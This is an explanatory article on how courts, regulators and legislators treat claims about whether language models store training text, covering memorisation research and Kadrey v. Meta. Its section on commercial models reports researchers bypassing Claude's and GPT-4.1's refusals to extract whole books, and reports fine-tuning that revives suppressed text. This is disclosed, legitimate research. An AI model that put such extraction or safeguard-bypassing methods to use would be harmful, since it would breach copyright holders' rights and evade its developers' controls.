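# Laws and policies that rest on claims about what AI models contain

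## What a trained model stores and how claims about it enter the law

Laws, court rulings and official guidance on artificial intelligence often depend on a factual claim about what a trained AI model contains. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large amount of text, much of it under copyright and some of it about living people. Courts, regulators and legislators have had to answer the technical question of whether any of that text remains in the model after training, and their answers conflict. Such an answer is an empirical premise, meaning a factual claim about how models work on which a legal rule, ruling or policy depends.

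Lemley and Cooper (2026) argue in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that if a model contains a copy of a novel, building the model was an act of reproduction under copyright law, and so is every download of it, even if nobody ever asks the model for the novel. Fair use, the American defence that excuses some unlicensed copying, may still apply. They count more than a hundred pending copyright lawsuits over generative AI. Francis, Do and Gray find similar consequences for privacy law in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* If a model contains personal information, a company that only blocks it from the model's answers may not have complied with a deletion request. A company that licenses the model may also take on the duties that come with licensing a large database of personal information.

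### From text to weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model outputs. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, has about 70 billion of them. In training, a program runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens.

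The prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. In Lemley and Cooper's example, a model given "The dog barked at the" may assign a higher probability to "cat" than to "chair" or "moon". To write text, software picks one token from the list, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt on the same set-up gives the same output. Most products instead pick tokens at random according to the probabilities, so a chatbot can answer the same question in different ways even though the model's weights stay the same.

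This process does not save the training text as a file. An engineer can point to the 1s and 0s that make up an ordinary document, but generally nobody can do the same for training text in a model. Lemley and Cooper stress that developers are not hiding this information; they typically don't have it either. A model like Stability AI's image generator is also too small to hold a copy of all its training data. Emad Mostaque, then head of the company, boasted in 2022 that training had compressed 2 billion images, about 100 terabytes, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, about the space needed for a letter or two of plain text.

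It can still reproduce particular items, and a little arithmetic shows how. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before:

P(t₁ … tₙ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

If a model gives each correct token in a fifty-token passage a probability of one half, which is already high, it will produce the full passage about once in a million billion attempts. If the probability is 0.99 per token, it will produce the passage about six times in ten. Most text in the training data has far lower probabilities than that, but some of it does reach that level, and repetition in the training data makes this more likely.

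### Memorisation, extraction and suppression

Researchers call this memorisation. In a definition meant for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann's *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024) treats a piece of training data as memorised when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model by any means. Extraction is a narrower term for getting a model to output memorised text by deliberately prompting it. Output suppression means stopping a model or product from showing information that may remain in the weights.

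The opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* shows how memorisation, extraction and suppression differ. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the unfinished phrase "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". At each step one token had a very high probability, and picking the most probable token each time reproduced the novel's text word for word. The memorisation is this uneven set of probabilities, which the weights encode whether or not anyone types the prompt. Typing the prompt and getting the novel's text back is extraction. If a company offered the same model through a chat service, with a filter that blocked any answer matching a database of books, the user would see a refusal. This filtering is suppression, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

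Other suppression methods do change the weights, by training the model further to avoid unwanted output. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that these methods make such output less likely but don't guarantee that the model can never produce it. So a chatbot's refusal to recite a book is poor evidence about whether its weights contain the book. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which permanently withholds one page in ten from its search snippets although its database holds complete scans.

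Extraction reveals something about a model when the prompt doesn't already contain the text that comes out. Some people doubt that it reveals anything and attribute the copying to the prompt. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that with a precise enough way of measuring a toothpick, and of translating the measurement into English, you could find that day's *New York Times* in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply with the example of a program that repeats whatever the user types. It can "generate" any article, but only after the user has supplied the whole article. A four-word prompt does not contain the sentences that follow it in the novel. Llama also doesn't yield every text equally well, as the toothpick would. When Lemley and Cooper tried the same procedure on *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in Llama's training data, they got fluent prose with some of the right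 character names but no near-verbatim stretch of the book.

That failure does not prove that the model memorised no passages from *Sandman Slim*, since another prompt or method might extract some. The same is true of any failed extraction, although a properly controlled success does show memorisation.

### Four routes into the law

Claims about what a model stores enter the law most visibly through courts' findings of fact. The parties submit evidence, often from opposing experts, and the judge decides which account to accept. Courts have already reached different findings about models. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs.

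A premise can also enter the law because a party concedes it. Judges in adversarial systems decide what the parties dispute, so if one side accepts the other's account of the technology, for tactical reasons or because testing it costs too much, the court will usually rely on that account without examining it. Concessions can also keep a question out of court. Lemley and Cooper note that defendants in the American lawsuits over training concede that their training datasets contain copies and defend those copies as fair use. Those cases therefore don't present the question of whether the weights contain another copy.

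Regulators' guidance is a third route by which claims about models enter the law, and its authors are not cross-examined. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data. Denmark's regulator had assumed much the same in its 2023 guidance for public bodies. Francis and colleagues report that the Danish regulator knew attackers could re-identify people from some models. It classed such an attack as a data breach but still held that the model was not personal data. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, reasoned in 2025 that because weights are fixed in a tangible medium, anything contained in them is a fixed copy too. Lemley and Cooper find no support for this position in case law.

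Finally, a legislature can write the premise into a definition, as California did with AB 1008, a 2024 bill amending the state's main consumer privacy act. The draft provided that personal information can exist in "the model weights of artificial neural networks". *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the bill's hearing, records the dispute over this provision. A coalition of industry associations objected that weights are mathematical values that "do not contain personal data" and that nobody can extract such data from them in a form linked to an individual. The bill's author, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, answered that models can recite large segments of their training data, and likened text-generating systems to .zip files.

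Both sides overreached. A language model, unlike a .zip file, does not give back everything that went into it. The bill's author then agreed to new wording that ends the list of formats with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". A memo by the state's privacy regulator, CPPA (2024), contains the full list, which starts with paper documents, printed images and vinyl records. The industry still objected. In a veto request published by CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, the coalition called the wording "inaccurate and misleading" and complained that the bill never defined "AI systems". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2024.

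The final text replaced the draft's claim about what weights contain, which nobody can check by looking at them, with wording about what a system can output, which people can test. But a system includes its filters, and a legislative analysis from August 2024 suggested that companies could meet deletion requests by filtering. Francis and colleagues conclude that the act does not necessarily treat the model itself as containing personal information.

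### Facts about a dispute and facts about the world

Courts rely on two sorts of fact, which the American scholar Kenneth Culp Davis named in a 1942 article on evidence before administrative agencies. Adjudicative facts concern the immediate parties: who did what, where, when, how and with what motive. Legislative facts are general facts that help courts, as well as legislatures, decide what the law or policy should be.

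Adjudicative and legislative facts get very different scrutiny. Under Rule 201 in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence*, a federal judge may accept an adjudicative fact without proof only if it is beyond reasonable dispute. The rule does not cover legislative facts. As an example of these, its drafters cited a 1958 case in which the Supreme Court kept an old bar on spouses testifying against each other because such testimony would be "likely to destroy almost any marriage", a factual claim that is open to dispute. Davis defended the use of such claims, arguing that judge-made law would stop growing if judges could think only about indisputable facts.

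In AI cases, a broad claim about models can face a lighter test than a narrow one, even though the broad claim is much more likely to be wrong. Suppose a novelist sues Meta. Whether Llama 3.1 70B continues a certain prompt with a certain page of her novel is an adjudicative fact, which she must prove. But if a court rests a rule on the claim that language models store no text, that claim is a legislative fact, and the judge may take it from a brief or an article.

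The two are also hard to separate. Proctor (2024), in *Rethinking Legislative Facts*, argues that courts should drop the category of legislative fact, because classifying a fact as legislative does not determine who should find it or how. One of her examples is *Glossip v. Gross*, a 2015 death-penalty case about whether the sedative midazolam leaves a prisoner unable to feel pain. The Supreme Court deferred to the trial judge's finding as it would to any ordinary finding of fact, although a drug's effect is not specific to the parties in one case. Models raise the same problem, because how Llama responds to a prompt is evidence about one defendant's product but is equally true in every other lawsuit over that product.

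Legislative facts can also go out of date. Proctor recounts a 1924 case on emergency rent control in which the Supreme Court accepted that a law valid during the emergency could cease to operate once the emergency ended. Claims about AI models can become outdated much faster than the facts in that case.

### How a premise fails

An empirical premise can be false, true on average but false for some items, or true without supporting the legal conclusion. Later sections sort claims by these three problems, and some claims have more than one.

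The California coalition's statement about weights is an example of a false premise. It was a universal denial, so a single counterexample disproves it, and one had existed since 2023. Researchers had prompted Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model, with the name "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a grainy but near-exact copy of a photograph of her from the training data. The picture could be extracted, whatever form it takes in the weights, and it showed an identifiable person.

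Premises that hold only on average are harder to catch, because the evidence for them is often good. It is fair to say that models mostly learn general patterns and memorise little. Some estimates put the memorised share of training sequences between 0.1% and 10%, though Lemley and Cooper warn that even these figures depend on the particular model, data and extraction method. But courts decide cases about particular books. J. K. Rowling and Richard Kadrey both had novels in Llama's training data, and a general statement about whether Llama memorised the books it was trained on would be wrong for one of them. Claimants can make the same mistake, because proof that a model memorised one novel is little evidence that it memorised another.

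The remaining error is drawing the wrong legal conclusion from a true technical fact. AI companies have correctly told courts that their models learn "statistical correlations" in text, but a model that does so may still hold a copy of a work. Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that sufficiently detailed correlations can describe anything perfectly, including a whole article. Under American copyright law, an object that holds a work in fixed form is a copy, whatever the technology, if someone can perceive or reproduce the work from it, directly or with a machine. An MP3 file can therefore be a copy of a song even though it consists of numbers.

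Going straight from memorisation in the engineers' sense to a copy in the lawyers' sense is just as big a leap. Cooper and Grimmelmann make it, arguing that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it, though not necessarily an infringing one. Lemley and Cooper, however, expect American courts to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. (Cooper co-wrote both papers. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, though he had no clients as of July 2026.) According to Lemley and Cooper, a passage that comes out once in a thousand attempts can be strong evidence of memorisation, but it might still not count as a copy under the reading they expect courts to adopt.

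## Developers' assurances that models hold no copies, and the experiments that tested them

In August 2023 the US Copyright Office opened a public inquiry into AI and copyright, and AI companies responded with claims about what their models contain. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) quotes two of the plainest. OpenAI wrote that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from" and described them as "large strings of numbers". Google wrote that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model, whether text, images or other formats. Both denials, like the California industry coalition's statement about weights, allow no exceptions.

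### What the statements were meant to establish

The companies were defending training as fair use. They had copied enormous numbers of works to train their models, and their case was stronger if the models kept nothing of those works. In a 2023 filing, *Comments of a16z*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, wrote that AI models "are not vast warehouses of copyrighted material" and that anyone who suggests they are misunderstands the technology. The firm argued that developers copy works to extract facts and statistical patterns, which copyright does not protect, rather than to keep the protected expression. It likened training to search engines and Google Books, where courts excused the copying of whole works because the copies were used to extract information.

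Meta similarly described training as a transformative process that extracts statistical information from language, according to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*. The Copyright Alliance (2023), which represents rightsholders, quoted Anthropic's view that such transformative use "has been recognized as lawful in the past". The Alliance replied that a transformative purpose is no longer enough to make a use lawful, citing the Supreme Court's ruling in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince.

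OpenAI (2024) also told the Office in a June 2024 letter that some uses would exceed fair use, such as "displaying long excerpts from a work" to a user, and that it makes agreements with partners for these uses. So even on OpenAI's view of the law, it matters whether a model can produce long excerpts.

Defendants in the lawsuits call memorisation a rare "bug", according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that its models are "trained to not replicate works for consumption by the public", TechSpot reported. This is much weaker than the 2023 statement because it concerns what OpenAI trains its models to do, and a model could fit that description while its weights still encoded whole chapters.

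News/Media Alliance (2023), a publishers' trade group, disputed the developers' point about strings of numbers by citing a 1908 Supreme Court case about player pianos. The Court had held that the pianos made no copies of the music, because humans could not perceive the music in them. Congress reversed the decision by statute the following year.

Andreessen Horowitz made a more qualified claim than Google, allowing for some memorisation. In a footnote, it cited research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that found memorisation rates of roughly 1% in models trained on data without duplicates. The firm called such rates "extremely small".

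In 2021 Carlini's group extracted verbatim training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, so OpenAI's denial, which covered all models, was already wrong when OpenAI made it. The group later showed that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise a passage that appears repeatedly in the training data. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others extracted training text from ChatGPT. They counted output as training text only if at least 50 tokens in a row exactly matched text in a large collection that resembled the model's likely training data.

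These early studies recovered mostly short snippets, and researchers usually reported such results as an average over a whole training set. Three later studies tested individual books.

### How many tries a passage takes

The standard test for extraction takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it returns the next 50 exactly. The software always picks the most probable token, so the result is yes or no. For products that pick tokens at random, it is more useful to measure how often the passage would come out. Cooper and colleagues therefore used probabilistic extraction, which Hayes and colleagues had introduced. This method multiplies the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens, as in the formula given earlier, to get the chance that one try succeeds.

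Suppose each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9. The chance of getting the whole passage in one try is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%.

A single try at extracting a 50-token passage, with a probability of 0.9 per token, succeeds only about 0.5% of the time, but a user can try again. If *p* is the chance of success in one try, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 92% for 500 tries. At 0.99 per token, one try succeeds about 60% of the time, and two tries succeed at least once about 84% of the time. Longer passages are harder to extract. At 0.9 per token, a 100-token passage comes out about three times in 100,000 tries, roughly 200 times less often than the 50-token passage.

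Instead of making these tries, the researchers run the model once over the real passage and multiply together the probabilities it assigned to the correct tokens. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which they can get from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its chance was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries. To reach that, a passage of 50 tokens needs an average probability of about 87% per token. (The average here is a geometric mean, the kind that suits multiplication.)

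Luck is not a plausible explanation for the 50-token passages that passed the threshold. The researchers checked this by testing models on books they could not have memorised. They ran models from Meta's Llama family on novels published in 2025, after training had ended. In one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations came near the threshold. Every other passage fell short by a factor of more than a trillion. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only four small areas of the book registered, all of them famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama.

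### Two hundred books in fourteen open models

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. They drew half the sample at random and chose the other half by hand, including books by authors who were suing Meta, some very popular books and some obscure ones. They tested 100-token passages starting every ten characters through each book, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated the share of each book's text that fell within at least one extracted passage.

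The share was tiny for most books and most models. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised more than any other model in the study, yielded less than 2% of most of the books. No model memorised much of David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* beyond its copyright notice. For *Sandman Slim*, the Richard Kadrey novel discussed earlier, the share was below 0.4% in the models for which the study gives figures.

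Some books were exceptions. From Llama 3.1 70B, the method recovered effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*. The table gives the share of the *Harry Potter* novel in passages that each model has at least a 1%, 10% or 50% chance of generating in one try. The developers trained all three models on Books3, and the last is an open research model.

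| Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

So the same book in the same training collection can end up almost entirely in one model and hardly at all in another. Model size explains part of the difference, but the two Llama models are nearly the same size. Within each size class, Meta's newer models generally memorised more from particular books than its older ones. Developers' training choices clearly affect how much a model memorises, though nobody fully understands why models memorise some text and not the rest.

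The sliding window recovers a book only in 50-token pieces, and anyone using it to pirate a novel would already need half of the text. For *Harry Potter*, the researchers therefore tried something closer to real copying. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the start of the first line, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it generate text 50 tokens at a time, using its own output as the next prompt. The only other text they supplied was chapter headings, which they inserted where the model tended to stop. With about a hundred lines of ordinary code, they generated the whole 304-page novel with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

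The averages that defendants cite don't reveal whether a model has memorised particular books in full. Llama 3.1 70B memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but a few hundred fully memorised books in a collection of nearly 200,000 would barely change that figure.

Claimants also face a problem, because many of the lawsuits are class actions. In these, a few authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and courts allow this only if the members of the class share the main questions of fact. Cooper and colleagues argue that authors don't share the questions about memorisation, because it varies from book to book, even between books by the same writer.

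The low figures also need some caution because they depend on the prompt. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Longer prompts did not help with every book, and for some the gains were slight.

### Commercial models with safeguards

A developer could accept all this and answer that its own product is different. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their main models, and they suppress copyrighted text through training and filters. Outsiders also mostly can't see the token probabilities that the sliding-window method requires.

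In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such products in August and September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more until the model refused or signalled the end of the book, or until they had used up their budget of requests. They supplied no further text from the book. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers got past their safeguards with a simple technique that others had already published.

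They scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that a model reproduces in long, almost word-for-word passages. A program finds stretches of the output that match the book in the same order and joins those separated by only a few differing words. It then discards any stretch shorter than 100 words and divides the number of matching words left by the number of words in the book. The measure is strict and will miss some copying, such as passages reproduced out of order.

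In their best runs, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They also recovered at least 94% of three other books from Claude, one in copyright and two, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, out of copyright.

Each number comes from a single run, with settings the researchers chose separately for each model to extract as much text as possible, so the numbers shouldn't be used to rank the companies. GPT-4.1 scored low because it stopped complying at the end of the first chapter, which reflects its safeguards more than its weights. The researchers tried 13 books and chose most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, so the results don't describe books in general. Even with this selection, most experiments recovered 10% of the book or less.

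But the results do show that memorisation is not limited to open-weight models. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on September 9, 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of the 90 days, the procedure still worked on some of the systems despite their safeguards.

### Fine-tuning brings suppressed text back

GPT-4.1's refusals may have hidden text that its weights still encoded. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning an OpenAI model could bring such text out. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular task. OpenAI and Google sell it as a service for adapting models to customers' needs.

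The researchers cut novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a plot summary of each. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, to turn the summaries back into the full text, a task close to what a commercial writing assistant does. Finally, they gave the models summaries from books kept out of the fine-tuning (81 books by 47 authors) and compared the output with the originals.

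Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote scenes that followed the plot in its own words, and its longest match with any of the books was 26 words. After fine-tuning only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced text by more than 30 other authors. They reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, and the longest single passages exceeded 460 words.

This 85–90% figure comes from a much looser measure than Ahmed and colleagues' near-verbatim recall, so the two are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues took 100 samples for every excerpt and counted a word of the book as covered if any sample contained it in a matching run of at least five words. Runs that short often match by chance. When the researchers scored the models' output against unrelated books, they got about 11%. The average for authors outside the fine-tuning data was much higher, at 48.5%, but over three quarters of the covered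 words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of more than 50. Someone who didn't already have the book could not reconstruct it from these fragments.

For a few books, the result holds under a much stricter measure that counts only passages of more than 50 words. Such passages from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and the figure for *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* was 43.6%, which is more of a novel's wording than any plot summary contains.

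The summaries could still have accounted for some of the matches, since they kept the characters' names and the order of events. Before scoring, Liu and colleagues removed phrases that appeared in the prompt. They also checked whether summaries that shared more with the original led to longer matches, and found almost no correlation.

Liu and colleagues used Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* to test whether the models had learned the text they reproduced from the fine-tuning itself. Models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, reproduced about as much of Atwood's book as models fine-tuned on Murakami's. Models fine-tuned on computer-generated stories reproduced hardly any long passages. Woolf's and Murakami's novels don't contain Atwood's text, so the wording must have come from the original training. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that real literature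 resembles the text used in that training, and that fine-tuning on it reactivates what the models memorised.

Llama 3.1 405B, a larger relative of the 70B model, allowed a more direct check, because Meta published its weights both before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. On the same measure, coverage of the tested books reached 92.0% in the earlier version and was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the chatbot version. After fine-tuning on Murakami, it rose again to between 49.7% and 80.3%, which showed that Meta's chatbot training had suppressed the books' text without removing it.

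Liu and colleagues' unqualified claim that language models retain copies of the works they were trained on is too broad. Their test books include many prize-winners and bestsellers, and coverage rose with a book's popularity, measured by its number of Goodreads ratings (the rank correlation was 0.70). Cooper and colleagues' random sample suggests that models usually retain little of novels with few readers and few quotations online.

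### How much a model can hold

Language models, like Stability AI's image generator, are too small to hold all of their training data. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict any part of them only by memorising it. As they added more strings, the total amount memorised levelled off, and they took that level as the model's capacity.

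For a model with 70 billion parameters the estimate gives

70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits, or about 31.5 gigabytes.

Meta reports training Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is about 60 trillion characters at roughly four characters per token. Very good compression reduces English text to roughly one bit per character, so the training data would need around 60 trillion bits, some 240 times the capacity of the 70-billion-parameter model. Even if the model stored nothing else, it could hold less than half a percent of its training data.

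*The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which at the same rate is about 34 kilobytes, so the model would have room for roughly 930,000 books of that length. Limited capacity therefore rules out the claim that a model contains everything, but not the claim that it contains a particular novel, and it may not even rule out the claim that it contains all of Books3. Cooper and colleagues provide better evidence that Llama 3.1 70B doesn't hold that collection, since they extracted only 0.6% of random passages.

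The estimate is rough at this scale. The largest models that Morris and colleagues trained had about 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B has nearly 50 times as many. The figure was fairly stable across the sizes they tried, which is some reason to extend it, but nobody has shown that it holds for models this large or for those with a different design. Random strings also differ from prose. A model trained on real text uses much of its capacity for grammar, facts and style, which leaves less for particular passages, but what it learns also makes sentences more predictable, so it needs fewer bits to memorise each one. Even if the estimate were several times too high or too low, the conclusions about the training data as a whole and about a single novel would be the same.

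### Which version of "no copies" survives

OpenAI's and Google's 2023 statements are true only if "copy" means something like a readable file. Some models' weights encode whole novels closely enough for ordinary software to write them out. A policymaker who read "no copy of the training data" would be unlikely to have expected that. Whether such an encoding is legally a copy is a separate question.

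The experiments are more consistent with Andreessen Horowitz's argument about purpose. None of them suggests that developers train models to store books, and memorisation looks more like a side effect that developers have only partly controlled. This may well help developers in a fair-use case, but a court can't infer from it what a given model contains.

Whether OpenAI's 2025 assurance about outputs holds depends on the safeguards and on how people use the model. An ordinary user who asks a chatbot for a scene from a novel will usually get new prose. Someone determined to get the original text may succeed, and a company that fine-tunes a model to write fiction could get it unintentionally.

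Developers can still accurately say that language models do not retain most of the works in their training data in any form that researchers have been able to recover. For an average book, that is the safest assumption, but it remains an assumption until somebody tests the particular model on that book. Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model. With a commercial model, usually only the developer can run the most informative test, because only the developer has full access to the weights and the token probabilities. Authors who sue have to rely on whatever they can get the model to output. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in the first American rulings on training, both judges noted that the authors had not shown substantial extraction.

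## Kadrey v. Meta: a finding that the model could not reproduce the books

Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta in July 2023, and ten more authors, including Junot Díaz and Ta-Nehisi Coates, later joined the suit. They accused Meta of downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Meta did not deny copying the books but argued that the copying was fair use, which lets people copy a work without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant used, and the effect on the work's market, which normally matters most.

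On June 25, 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that training Llama on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. He also found that Llama would produce no more than about 50 words of any of the books, even when someone tried hard to extract them, and that nobody could use it to read the books at the time.

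### How the experts arrived at fifty words

Meta's expert, Lyle Ungar, used prompts designed to make a model return its training data, a method Meta called adversarial prompting. Chhabria wrote that Ungar could get no model to generate more than 50 tokens from the authors' books. The authors' expert, Cristina Lopes, did not do much better, getting 50 tokens in 60% of her tests with the Llama model most prone to repeating its training data. Chhabria counted a token as a word or punctuation mark, and later in the order he wrote "50 words". But many tokens are only pieces of words, so 50 tokens usually come to fewer than 50 words.

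*Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes Ungar's testimony that, on average, "one short passage of roughly 50 tokens" per book could be reconstructed "with some statistical probability". Some books may therefore have yielded several passages and others none. Chhabria treated this average as a maximum, though he also cited the experts' reports, which may have supported a maximum.

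Researchers also ask for a 50-token continuation in the standard extraction test. If the experts used that test, the number partly reflects its setup, because the test would have recorded only 50 tokens even from a model that could have continued for a full page. The order does not specify how long a passage they asked for.

Chhabria also relied on a concession by Lopes. He wrote that she had testified that Llama was not able to reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. In the exchange, which appears in Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), a lawyer asked Lopes whether it was correct that she was "not offering any opinion" that Llama could do this, and she answered, "Correct." That answer did not say that Llama was unable to do it. The difference may have been small, since Meta also cited testimony by Lopes that only a few passages came out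 of any book, and the judge had no evidence from the authors that Llama could do more.

The order does not name the Llama versions that the experts tested. According to the order, Meta had released three generations by April 2024, and they differ greatly in what they memorised. It is also unclear whether the experts tested the models before or after Meta trained them further to stop them repeating copyrighted text. Chhabria took the results as a sign that this extra training, which Meta called "mitigations", had worked, so at least some of the tested models had probably received it. If so, the tests may be better evidence of what the models would output than of what their weights contained.

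The plaintiffs' lawyers quoted an internal Meta document that raised this problem. It warned that merely "obfuscating" training data, by preventing the model from repeating it verbatim, "doesn't seem super ethical". Another document described Llama as "annoyingly good at quoting books". Meta replied that such documents showed it was trying to avoid infringement, and cited an employee's testimony that the rate of repetition was "very close to zero".

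The plaintiffs' lawyers did not argue strongly that Llama could reproduce the books. They acknowledged that the mitigations might prevent it from reciting entire novels, and relied more on its ability to imitate an author's style, which copyright does not protect.

### What the finding decided

The 50-word finding helped Meta on three of the four factors. On the purpose of the copying, the authors argued that Llama just repackaged their books, and Chhabria answered that outputting 50 words of a book does not repackage it. On the amount copied, he reasoned that Meta's use of whole books mattered little because its models would not output any meaningful part of them.

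The finding mattered most for the market. Chhabria described three ways in which training might harm the sales of a book:

- The model might reproduce the book, or something very close to it, so that people read the output instead.
- Unlicensed training might deprive the author of licence fees from AI companies.
- The model might help people flood the market with competing books that copy nothing from the original, which he called market dilution.

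Because of the 50-word finding, Chhabria rejected the claim that people could read the books through Llama. He compared Llama with Google Books, which an appeals court had held to be fair use even though its snippets could add up to as much as 16% of a book. His legal reason for rejecting the argument about lost licence fees did not depend on the model's contents. He found the argument circular, because any fair use could be said to cost the owner a fee for that same use.

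Chhabria thought the market dilution argument would often win cases like this one for plaintiffs. But the authors had not mentioned it in their complaint and offered no real evidence of it. Meta's expert found that Llama 3's release had no discernible effect on their sales. Chhabria wrote that the authors "made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record" for the right one, and that his conclusion on market harm "may be in significant tension with reality".

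So the finding mattered to the result, but less than the lack of evidence on market dilution. If the experts had extracted long passages, the authors would have had an argument about market harm to put to a jury. Good evidence of dilution could also have got them to a jury, even if Llama had memorised nothing, because many new romance novels can reduce an author's sales without repeating any of her sentences.

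### *Sandman Slim* and *Harry Potter*

Cooper and colleagues published their first results in May 2025, between the hearing in the case and the ruling. One of them, Mark Lemley, had earlier represented Meta in the same lawsuit. The researchers tested models on Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, using the probabilistic method described in the previous section. For each model, the table gives the share of the novel made up of passages that the model had at least the stated chance of producing in one try.

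| Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% | At least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| Llama 1 65B | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 0.22% |

The same method recovered about 91% of the first *Harry Potter* novel from Llama 3.1 70B at the 1% threshold. For *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B scored about the same as Pythia, a much smaller model that had memorised almost nothing of *Harry Potter*. The little that the models memorised of Kadrey's book may be stock text, such as a copyright notice, rather than his prose.

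The 50-word limit, read literally, is probably too low even for this book. In a novel of 100,000 words, 0.38% is 380 words, or several separate passages. But a reader would need to type in the text before each passage, and might need a hundred tries to get some of them. Together, the passages are about a fortieth of the share that Google Books could show. Chhabria's practical conclusion, that nobody could use Llama to read *Sandman Slim*, is well supported even by a more sensitive test than the ones he describes.

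The same study had little success extracting text from *M. Butterfly*, a play by David Henry Hwang, another of the plaintiffs. This further supports the ruling, but memorisation varies so much between books that these two results don't show that the same is true of all the others in the case.

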